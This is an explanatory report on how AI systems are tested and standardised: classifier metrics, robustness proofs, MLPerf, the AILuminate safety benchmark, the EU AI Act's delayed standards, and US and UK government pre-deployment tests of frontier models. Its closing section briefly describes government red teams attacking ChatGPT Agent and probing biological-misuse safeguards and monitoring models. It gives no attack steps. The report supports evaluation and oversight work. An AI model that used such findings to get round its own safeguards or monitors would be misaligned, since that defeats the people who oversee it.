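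Two other metrics are more informative. Recall is the share of true cases that the program finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The specification combines them in a single score:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

When β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and when β = 2, recall counts more. The table shows the results for the program that flags nobody and for two imaginary products.

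| Program | Patients found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 of 10 | 0 | 99.0% | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Product A | 8 of 10 | 30 | 96.8% | 80% | 21% | 33% | 51% |
| Product B | 4 of 10 | 0 | 99.4% | 40% | 100% | 57% | 45% |

Product A finds the most patients but has the lowest accuracy of the three. It scores higher than product B on F₂ and lower on F₁. SC 42 explains what β does but lets the tester choose its value, so each supplier could choose the value that favours its own product.

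An annex gives a similar example with three classes of very different sizes. The classifier's F₁ score is 63.9% if each class counts equally and 87.6% if large classes count for more. On the smallest class alone, it is 19.8%. The tester may choose which kind of average to use but has to report the basis for the choice.

Training each model several times gives a better comparison, but large models are expensive to train. For such cases SC 42's specification describes the McNemar test, which needs only one trained copy of each model and counts the items that only one of them gets right. If one model alone is right on 30 items and the other alone on 12, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. The specification also allows testers to simulate the working environment if they cannot reproduce it. It includes formulas for response time, throughput and energy per correct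 answer, because a more accurate model may be useless to a company if it answers too late.

ISO/IEC (2026) registered a draft successor in May 2026. It will replace the specification with a full International Standard that also covers regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping unlabelled items) and recommendation. A chatbot's written answers fit none of these tasks well, and a separate SC 42 group is drafting a document on evaluating language systems.

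### Testing robustness by proof and by sampling

A classifier that does well on clean test data may fail when the lighting changes or someone makes a typing error. Robustness is the ability to keep performing well under such changes. SC 42 began its 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks with a technical report in which ISO/IEC (2021) surveyed existing methods. In Part 2, a full standard, ISO/IEC (2023) covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a certain property.

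The tester first describes the network as a mathematical function, then states the property precisely, for example that a picture of a car will still get the label "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A program then looks for a proof, and may find one, find a counterexample or reach no conclusion.

Suppose a toy network takes two pixel values, a and b, and outputs "car" whenever 2a − b is positive. For a picture with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the result is 0.7, so the output is "car". If each pixel may vary by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is still positive, so no change of this size can alter the output. If each pixel may vary by up to 0.3, the lowest result is 2 × 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the picture that produces it is a counterexample. A common method for real networks calculates such ranges through many layers, and they tend to widen along the way.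 A final range that spans zero is therefore inconclusive, because there may be no actual picture that changes the output.

A proof of this kind covers only small changes to one picture. Proofs about all possible inputs are easier to set up when each input has a clear meaning, as in an air traffic collision avoidance system. With photographs, it is hard to define which grids of pixels count as meaningful images. ISO/IEC acknowledge that formal methods can have trouble with large networks. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) goes further and says that formal verification of large models is generally not achievable.

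Part 3 covers sampling, which works on larger networks but does not provide proof. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft in December 2025, and voting has since closed. In the simplest method, the tester measures performance in normal and altered conditions and takes the difference. In other methods, the tester repeatedly makes a specific change, such as swapping neighbouring letters in a text, and counts how often the output changes when it should not.

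The tester must set a threshold before testing and justify it in writing, so a firm cannot change it after seeing the results. But the firm still chooses the threshold. Suppose a speech recogniser for German gets 95% of sentences right in a quiet room and 88% in a noisy street. The firm may call it robust if it had allowed a drop of ten points, but not if it had allowed only five.

The draft also covers changes made to a network after testing. Engineers often convert a finished model to a less precise number format so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This can make the model less robust, so they should check whether the converted version still meets the thresholds. One method in the draft, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off to see how much its answers vary. Because this takes a lot of computing, testers may use fewer runs or apply dropout to only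 some layers.

### A list of qualities and a guide to software testing

ISO/IEC 25059, published in June 2023, is a quality model, a structured list of properties that a buyer or developer may want to specify. It extends an older series on software quality. Its contents list, as reproduced for the European edition (ISO/IEC, 2024), includes user controllability, functional correctness, robustness, transparency and "intervenability", or how far an operator can step in. A hospital writing a contract for screening software could notice from the list that it had asked for accuracy but not for a way to switch the software off. The model provides terms for such requirements, but the hospital decides how much of each property it needs.

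The committee marked the standard for revision on 31 October 2023, four months after publication, according to ISO/IEC (2023). One reason was that the software standards it builds on were also changing. National bodies voted on the second edition between December 2025 and March 2026. According to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), this edition adds environmental sustainability and a separate model for AI services. CEN lists July 2027 as the publication date of the European version, so the revision may take nearly four years.

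The draft refers readers to the newer 42119 series for the testing itself. ISO/IEC (2025) published Part 2 of that series, a technical specification, in November 2025. It adapts ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an existing series on software testing, to AI. The tester chooses test methods based on the risks of the particular system. If the main risk of the screening software is that it misses patients from a small minority group, the tester might collect extra cases from that group before testing response speed.

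In its 2025 plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 expected to work within three years on additional parts that would provide an introduction and tests for machine-learning systems that stay fixed after training. It expected tests for systems that keep learning during use to be at least five years away. Those systems are harder to test because they change after the test.

### MLPerf and its run rules

In 2018 researchers from Google, Baidu, Stanford, Harvard and Berkeley announced MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for how fast a computer can train and run machine-learning models. Chip makers such as Nvidia and Intel soon took part. Since 2020 an industry consortium, MLCommons, has run the benchmarks. NIST left speed tests of AI hardware out of its 2021 plan. The companies specified the model, the data, the metric and the score a system had to reach, all of which SC 42 left open. Much of their rulebook deals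 with problems their engineers had run into.

The training benchmark measures how long a machine takes to train a model to a set quality. Images processed per second would be simpler to measure, but a machine can raise that number by using cruder arithmetic or larger batches of data, and then need more passes over the data to reach the same quality. Suppose one machine processes 10,000 images a second and needs 60 passes through 1.28 million images, while another processes 12,000 a second and needs 80 passes. The first finishes in 128 minutes and the second in 142.

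*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) explains several other rules. Training starts from random numbers, so the same machine can take noticeably different times from one run to the next. A company must therefore submit five runs for image tasks and ten for other tasks. The organisers drop the fastest and slowest and average the rest. They chose five runs so that about 90% of the results from one image system would fall within 5% of each other. The measured time excludes up to 20 minutes of model set-up, because a company preparing a long training job would normally do this only once. The 20-minute cap stops companies from moving much of the work into the untimed period.

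Companies can enter a closed or an open division. In the closed division everyone trains the same model and may adjust only certain settings, so the results mainly reflect differences between machines. Companies in the open division may change the model. Large companies could still gain an advantage in the closed division by using more computing time to find good settings, so the organisers let entrants copy settings from one another and resubmit during the review period. Very large machines work best with very large batches of data, which the original training method for the image benchmark handled badly, so in the second round the organisers allowed a method designed for large batches. They also raised the benchmark's accuracy target from 74.9% to 75.9%.

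*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a second benchmark, which covers inference, or running a finished model. It has four scenarios because phones and data centres use models differently. A phone app may send one picture at a time, while a web service receives requests at random moments and has to answer nearly all of them within a time limit, such as 15 milliseconds for one image model. Companies may run the model with less precise numbers, as many chips are built to do, but it generally has to keep at least 99% of its original accuracy. They are not allowed to store and reuse answers.

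The number of requests comes from the same kind of calculation as the error range for the law exam in the first section. For the image tasks, the organisers wanted to be 99% confident that a machine answered 99% of requests in time, with a margin of 0.05 percentage points. That requires

n = 2.576² × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0005² ≈ 262,700

requests, which they rounded up to 270,336. A slow machine can take a long time to get through so many, and MLCommons later let companies stop earlier in exchange for a more cautious estimate of the response time.

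The first inference round produced more than 600 measurements from 14 organisations. Entrants helped write the test, which is an obvious conflict of interest, but they were also competitors and could inspect one another's submissions. Other weaknesses are that companies choose which benchmarks to enter, and that results from different rounds are hard to compare when the rules or targets have changed. The benchmarks are also little help in judging whether a model is good for its purpose, because the organisers fixed the accuracy in order to compare speed.

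### AILuminate and the grading of safety

MLCommons then tried the same approach on AI safety, which has no agreed unit of measurement. In 2023 it formed a group on the subject, whose first participants included staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The group released the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It sends a chatbot thousands of prompts that invite a harmful reply, in 12 categories such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy, and counts the replies that break the benchmark's written rules.

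Having people grade every reply from every new model would be too expensive, so a set of language models does the grading, and their errors affect the score. The group also kept about 12,000 prompts secret for official tests to guard against contamination, and made a similar number for practice. Each prompt in the first version was a single message, so the test could miss a chatbot that refuses one bad request but complies over a long conversation.

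Nobody knew what share of bad replies would count as safe, so the group mostly graded chatbots by comparing them with a reference built from small, openly available models. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) sets out five grades, four of which use this comparison. A chatbot gets "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many bad replies as the reference, "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. If 4% of the reference's replies are bad, a chatbot with 5% gets "Good" and one with 1.5% gets "Very Good". The top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit of 0.1% bad replies, and no chatbot earned that grade at the launch.

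A buyer can compare two chatbots that MLCommons graded against the same reference. The middle grades are less clear on their own. "Good" means roughly as safe as some small models from 2024, and if MLCommons replaced the reference with safer models, an unchanged chatbot could drop a grade.

### NIST's framework for managing risk

NIST's 2021 plan rejected a single measurement method for all of AI. It divided trustworthiness into accuracy, privacy, safety, security and several other properties, and said their relative importance depends on the setting. NIST also planned a framework for assessing trust and risk, which Congress had already ordered it to write.

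NIST published the *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, after more than 240 organisations had sent about 400 sets of comments on its drafts. The framework is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Map, the hospital with the screening software would identify what could go wrong, such as missed patients. Under Measure, it would choose metrics, starting with the most serious risks, and write down any risk that it could not or would not measure. It would test the software in conditions like those on its wards, record the test data and tools, and involve people who had not built the system. Under Manage, it would decide what to do about the results.

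NIST does not specify which metric to use in this process, such as recall, or what level the software must reach. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because NIST expected that to depend on the organisation, the use and the law. NIST also acknowledged that experts did not agree on reliable ways to measure many of the risks. A hospital could therefore follow the framework fully and still deploy software that finds only four in ten of the patients it should find, provided the hospital had measured this and decided to accept it.

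### Whether to fix metrics and thresholds

The committees and NIST were arguably right to hold back. Products A and B show that no single value of β suits everyone, since one hospital may fear missed patients most and another may lack the staff to follow up 30 false alarms. Fixed benchmarks would also have become outdated. The annex to the Bureau of Indian Standards text lists results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where the best system scores 99.82% and one from 1998 already scored 99.3%. By 2022, a buyer would have learned almost nothing from a mandatory MNIST test. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that year, and the specification's metrics do not suit its essays and conversations. In 2025 NIST still thought the field was moving too fast for a specific technical standard on testing.

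Leaving these choices to suppliers makes products harder to compare. Suppose two suppliers both follow TS 4213, but one reports F₁ on its own test data and the other reports F₂ on different data. A hospital still cannot tell which product finds more patients. It also cannot rely on the word "robust" if each supplier picked its own threshold. Suppliers have an interest in choosing lenient thresholds, and having to justify them helps only if somebody outside the firm reads the justification.

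MLPerf is evidence that companies will accept fixed metrics and targets, and that organisers can update them more often than ISO revises a standard. But its task was easier, because everybody agrees on what a second is and chip makers wanted a ranking they could use in advertising. AILuminate had no natural unit or pass mark, so its organisers had to invent both, which a committee writing for every industry would have had to do hundreds of times.

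The lack of thresholds in TS 4213 is easier to defend than its optional reporting. The standard lists what testers "should" report, which in ISO's language is a recommendation. The list includes the numbers of correct and incorrect answers of each type. A hospital comparing two products could use those counts to calculate recall, precision or F₂, whichever score the supplier advertised, although a fair comparison would still require running both products on the same patients. Reporting the counts takes almost no extra work, because the tester already has them. The list also includes the source and composition of the training data, which many firms treat as a trade secret, and that may be one reason the whole list is optional. SC 42 could have required the counts and left the training data as a recommendation.

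## European standards that carry legal weight, 2021 to 2026

A supplier can ignore SC 42's specification on testing classifiers without breaking the law, though it may lose a customer. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps control road traffic. A provider must show that its system meets these requirements before putting it on the market. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but the Act doesn't give a figure for accuracy or name a test.

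Since 1985, EU legislators have written the essential requirements and private standards bodies have supplied the technical detail, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

Applying a harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of compliance, which has financial value. Without that presumption, the company risks having a regulator reject its evidence of accuracy after the product is on sale. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess their own products only if they apply the standards in full. Otherwise, an outside body must do the assessment.

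Courts also treat harmonised standards differently from other standards. In 2016, in a dispute over crushed stone bought by an Irish builder, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public has an overriding interest in being able to read such standards. A weak test in a harmonised standard is also harder to replace than one in a benchmark such as MLPerf, whose organisers raised an accuracy target between two rounds. A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection to the standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw its approval of it.

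### What the Commission asked for

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and their joint committee, JTC 21, took it on. Accuracy is the request's sixth item and robustness its seventh, according to *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards work. The Commission used "accuracy" to mean how well a system does the job it was designed for, so the share of right answers is only one possible measure. It wanted specifications that would ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and let providers declare the metrics they used and the levels they reached. For robustness, it asked the committee to consider errors, faults and how a system interacts with its surroundings.

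JTC 21 cannot easily agree on a figure for appropriate accuracy, because its accuracy standard, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, "is not specific to any particular sector". For example, a camera system that looks for people on foot in a road tunnel, so that operators can stop the traffic, might find 95% of them. Whether that is appropriate depends on how often people walk into the tunnel, whether staff also watch the screens, and how many false alarms the operators will tolerate before they start ignoring them. A committee of tunnel engineers might agree on a figure, but JTC 21's standard also has to suit a program that ranks job applicants, where nobody can observe how the rejected applicants would have done.

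A vague standard may fail the Commission's review. Before approving a standard, Commission officials assess it using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices. Tests must be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources.

SC 42 usually lets the tester choose a threshold and explain the choice, which would probably count as room for arbitrary choices. A single threshold for all products would meet the checklist but be wrong for most of them. JTC 21 could instead prescribe how a provider sets its threshold. The provider would list the harms that a wrong answer could cause, pick a metric that reflects them, justify a threshold in writing before the test, and use data that resemble real conditions. An auditor could check each step.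 But one tunnel system could pass with 95% and another with 85%, and the auditor would have to judge whether the reasons for 85% were good enough, which is the kind of judgement the standard was supposed to replace.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all of the committee's drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission also rejected using the existing international standard on AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, for one item. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people. JTC 21 itself declined in 2024 to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

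### A draft on testing computer vision

In March 2026 JTC 21 released prEN 18281, a 56-page draft on measuring the accuracy of systems that interpret or produce images and video (CEN, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The committee organised it by task because a detection system must identify and locate objects in a picture, while an image generator must produce realistic and varied pictures. The draft defines nearly 40 metrics, matches them to tasks, and ends with requirements for resources such as test data.

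The tunnel system's task is object detection. The tester starts with pictures in which someone has drawn a box around every person. The system draws its own boxes, and the tester decides which ones count as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and the system's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 4,000 pixels and cover 6,000, so the result is 0.67. That counts as finding the person if the threshold is 0.5, but at 0.75 it counts as both a missed person and a false alarm.

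The draft defines detection accuracy as

true positives / (true positives + false negatives + false positives).

Suppose the pictures show 100 people and the system draws 100 boxes, of which 90 reach a threshold of 0.5 but only 60 reach 0.75. Detection accuracy is 90/110, or 82%, at 0.5 and 60/140, or 43%, at 0.75. The definition gives 0.5 as the typical value but does not require it. For a tunnel, the lower threshold is surely more sensible, since the system still stops the traffic when a box is 10 pixels off.

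Some of the rules are mandatory. Testers must be able to reproduce the calculation of every metric. If some classes are much rarer than others in the test data, testers must use an average that gives each class equal weight, or another established correction. SC 42's 2022 specification only gave advice on this. Testers' software must also handle cases such as division by zero, which can happen when calculating precision if the system draws no boxes.

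Testers must report certain settings too. One metric, expected calibration error (ECE), checks whether a system's stated confidence is justified. The tester sorts predictions into equal bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose the tunnel system makes half its predictions with 95% confidence and gets 85% of them right, and makes the other half with 65% confidence and gets 75% right. With ten bins, the error is 10 percentage points. With two bins, both groups fall into the upper bin, where confidence and accuracy both average 80%, so the error is zero. The draft therefore requires testers to state the number of bins. But JTC 21 put this requirement in a note, and the drafting rules that CEN shares with ISO don't allow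 requirements in notes, so an auditor could reasonably doubt that it is binding.

Other parts of the draft are unfinished. A passage on tracking describes a score that combines "X key types of errors", with the number not yet filled in. For precision and recall, the draft relies on the new edition of ISO/IEC 4213, which ISO and IEC had not yet published. For robustness, it refers to prEN 18229-2, but by July 2026 that number belonged to a draft on transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards portal.

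The metric definitions have no pass marks, so an auditor could use this document to check that a provider had calculated 82% correctly, but not whether 82% was enough. The committee also warns that the results describe a system at one point in time under defined conditions, and that the choice of metric depends partly on the consequences of an error.

### Missed deadlines and new dates

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the standards. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act*, a summary by the European Parliament's research service.

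In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments. A draft could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well, and the committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next edition. The boards wanted the standards by the last quarter of 2026. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments.

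Skipping the formal vote saves time but is risky for a test method, because many engineers outside the committee first see a draft during the enquiry. If one of them finds a wrong formula, the first edition could still contain it, and the Commission's review would be the last chance to catch the error before the standard gained legal effect. JTC 21 did not always skip the vote. The quality management standard went through a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

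According to Parliament's research service, the Council and the Parliament adopted an amendment on 29 May 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the law's high-risk rules and gives the late standards as one reason. The rules for uses such as hiring and traffic control now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as lifts, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Companies could hardly have followed standards that did not exist, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only bought itself time.

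On 21 October 2026 the European Parliament listed one published harmonised standard, on quality management, and described the rest as still in development. Parliament dates its publication to October, but Portail Qualité had already listed it as published in July. Neither source mentions a citation in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission has to review a standard before citing it. Following a standard gives no presumption of compliance until the Commission cites it. The quality management standard covers how a company organises its work and would not help an auditor measure a tunnel system.

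The standards on accuracy and robustness are further behind. Serbia's standards body, ISS (2025), took comments on a combined draft until 6 January 2026. JTC 21 later split the two subjects. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from its German member, DIN, lists accuracy as a new project begun on 4 August 2026, and work on robustness began the same day. Finland's standards body, SFS, took comments on a draft for testing language systems, *ISO/IEC DIS 23282* (2026), until 4 November. CEN plans to publish the computer vision standard in March 2027. As of December 2026, a year before the first high-risk rules apply, providers have no finished harmonised standard for showing that a system is accurate or robust enough.

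By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points their developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not give a presumption of compliance.

### Who sits in the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a breakdown of JTC 21's membership in January 2025. By its count, 55% of the 143 members in its sample came from companies or consultancies. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The group had to research members' affiliations itself because the committee's list gives only the national standards body that appointed each expert.

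A March 2025 questionnaire by the committee's task group on inclusiveness produced a different result. According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two results may be compatible. Some independents may be consultants, whom the Observatory grouped with companies, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer. The Commission has no official figures of its own and does not give the number of replies, and the questionnaire's results are on a platform closed to the public.

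Headcounts are a poor guide to influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the drafts on risk and quality management. The consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group, and the EU gives it an average of €1.37 million a year for its standards work in all fields. But such organisations have no vote, and they have told the Commission that the length and cost of the process make it hard to contribute.

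The critics mainly object that companies are helping to write tests their own products will have to pass, and that these tests fill in the details of a law meant to protect fundamental rights. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the Observatory, calls it "deeply problematic" to delegate public policymaking on AI to a private body. In July 2025 the group complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, make the minutes public, and adopt rules on balance like those for its own expert groups.

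The Commission replied that the work needs people with technical knowledge of the industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. The conflict-of-interest rules for its expert groups would exclude people from firms that sell AI. The argument for technical knowledge is strong when it concerns the practical limits of a test. Someone who has labelled thousands of tunnel pictures will know how differently two careful people draw a box around the same distant figure. If their boxes typically overlap by only 0.7, a threshold of 0.75 would fail systems for differences as small as those between people.

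But the same engineer may also know which threshold her employer's product can pass. Her knowledge justifies giving her a seat but not concealing who employs her. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the participating bodies, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but they generally cannot find out whether a company asked for a particular change.

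The Commission defends this secrecy by arguing that drafts have no legal effect and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the Court of Justice has not decided whether the public has a right to minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

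### Metrology institutes

Some testing experts work at national metrology institutes, which maintain their countries' measurement standards and have no AI products to sell. Article 15 of the Act requires the Commission to work with organisations such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities" on ways to measure accuracy and robustness.

France's Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) has evaluated AI systems since 2008, at first mainly for language processing. In 2021 it began certifying companies' processes for designing, developing, evaluating and maintaining AI. It wrote the requirements with a group that included AI companies, so it also depended on industry for some of its practical knowledge. LNE is part of INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation and security, which opened in 2025.

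Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB) has concentrated on reference data. In 2020 it released PTB-XL, a set of about 21,800 heart recordings from nearly 19,000 patients, with diagnostic labels. The set comes in ten parts so that researchers can train and test on the same split, and each patient's recordings are all in the same part. Researchers from PTB and the Technical University of Berlin have also made artificial images in which they know which pixels determine the right answer, and used them to test software that is supposed to show which parts of an image a neural network relied on. Popular methods often did no better than chance or simple edge detection.

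The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) studies how to state the uncertainty of machine-learning results. Since 2022, NPL, the Alan Turing Institute and the British Standards Institution (BSI) have run the AI Standards Hub, which trains people to take part in standards committees. BSI has remained a member of CEN and CENELEC since the UK left the EU, so British experts can still help draft European standards.

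To test a tunnel camera, an institute would have to collect and label pictures from many tunnels, because PTB's heart recordings would not help. It would have to do similar work for hiring software and the other high-risk uses. It would also need held-out data, which PTB-XL cannot provide because it is public.

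## Agreements for testing developers' models, 2023 to 2026

The most capable language models run on their developers' own computers, so outside testers can usually only send them questions, and only after release. Terms of service may also forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards. In 2023 no US law required companies to let government scientists test their models, so scientists who wanted to do more needed the developers' consent.

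### The first agreements

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led NIST to set up the US AI Safety Institute. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute would study the models' capabilities and risks, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

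The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). A company could therefore hold back a model, or offer it for only a few days, without breaking a contract. The announcement came as California's legislators prepared to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly (Reuters, 2024, *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing*). The pending vote gave both companies a reason to show that voluntary testing could work, though the timing doesn't prove that this was their motive.

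The institute also worked with developers more publicly, through a draft guideline, NIST AI 800-1, on how they should manage the risk that people deliberately misuse their models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments on the second draft by email or through a public docket until 15 March 2025. The guideline's later history is unclear. A March 2026 presentation by NIST lists the next three documents in the series, AI 800-2 to 800-4, but omits 800-1, perhaps only because the list covers evaluation and monitoring, not misuse.

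### Two joint tests in late 2024

The US and UK institutes first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024. They then tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. Both tests covered hacking, biology and software development, and the first also covered safeguards. The institutes say their testing time was limited but don't say how long it was.

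US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that, in testing Sonnet, staff first ran practice tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in their own set-up that limited the model's performance. They fixed these before running the full test. In many of the tasks, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task description and a list of tools, such as a command line. When the model proposed a command, the software ran it on an isolated computer and included the result in the next message to the model.

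The US hacking test used Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 challenges from professional competitions. In each, the model had up to 100 messages to find a hidden string of text, which a computer could check. Each model had ten attempts per challenge. The main score, Pass@10, counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, because a real user who can easily check the result can also keep trying. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten.

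The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, each next to the best score from any other model in the same test.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other model | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking at the level of an apprentice (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
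| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the third row, 0% means that the model being improved got no better, and 100% means that it matched the best human result.

In biology, the US institute used multiple-choice questions on practical research. Without tools, the upgraded Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on most sets of questions. With bioinformatics software, it did better than them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Such a test therefore measures the ability of a model with particular tools, and a tester who supplies better tools will get a higher score. The UK institute ran its own biology tests but did not publish the results.

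### How far the scores can be trusted

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that o1 scored 45.0% on the 40 US challenges, with a standard error of 8.0 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 29% to 61%. The runner-up's score of 35% is well within that interval.

All the models faced the same challenges, so a paired comparison like the McNemar test is more informative. o1 solved 18 challenges (45%), including all 14 that the upgraded Sonnet solved. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as four to none about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that o1 was better at hacking in general. But the three challenges that only o1 solved were all about cryptography.

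The institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet again in December to compare it with o1, which also provided a check on the tests' reliability. Sonnet's average success rate per attempt on the US challenges rose from 26.5% to 29.8%. Its Pass@10 score on the UK's apprentice-level tasks rose from 36% to 46%, a bigger change than its seven-point lead over the next model in November. Both reports name the same release of Sonnet. Luck and changes to the testers' software may each explain some of the difference. There were only 13 apprentice-level tasks in December, so each was worth nearly eight points. The o1 report also gives two figures for o1's score on the apprentice-level tasks, 46% in its summary and 36% in its results section.

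The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied for government testing often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its answers. Staff changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they warn that a version better suited to tool use might have scored higher. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one, so users had a somewhat different system from the one the government tested.

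The UK institute had written 32 of its 47 hacking tasks privately, partly to reduce the risk of contamination. The upgraded Sonnet did slightly worse on these than on the public ones. Contamination could explain the gap, but the private tasks may also have been harder. The difficulty ratings can't rule this out, because the reviewers knew which tasks were private and this could have biased them.

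The institutes gave both companies their findings before release but published them only afterwards, four weeks after release for Sonnet and 13 days after for o1. The institutes said the results should not be taken as a sign that either model was safe to release. OpenAI mentions the government tests in its safety report on o1 but leaves out the results.

The two institutes and Singapore's ran a pilot that autumn on Llama 3.1 405B. They needed no special access because Meta had made the model available for anyone to download. The tests NIST describes were three ordinary benchmarks, two of which the institutes thought were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. The institutes wanted to practise running the same test in three countries, and their experts met weekly to compare results.

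### What the companies changed in 2025

The Trump administration renamed the US institute CAISI in June 2025 and narrowed the range of risks it studies. NIST now says its centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and looks for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. The centre continued to test American models. According to an August 2025 update to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), it had signed new memoranda with both companies.

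By then, the US and UK teams were also spending months attacking the companies' safeguards and reporting what they found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two such projects. In July 2025 the US team examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. It found two security flaws that it first thought attackers could not use, but further analysis showed that they could. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

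The UK team tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave the team prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of the usual restrictions, internal policies, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The team sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI corrected product settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. Real attackers do not have this access, so some weaknesses would have been much harder for them to find.

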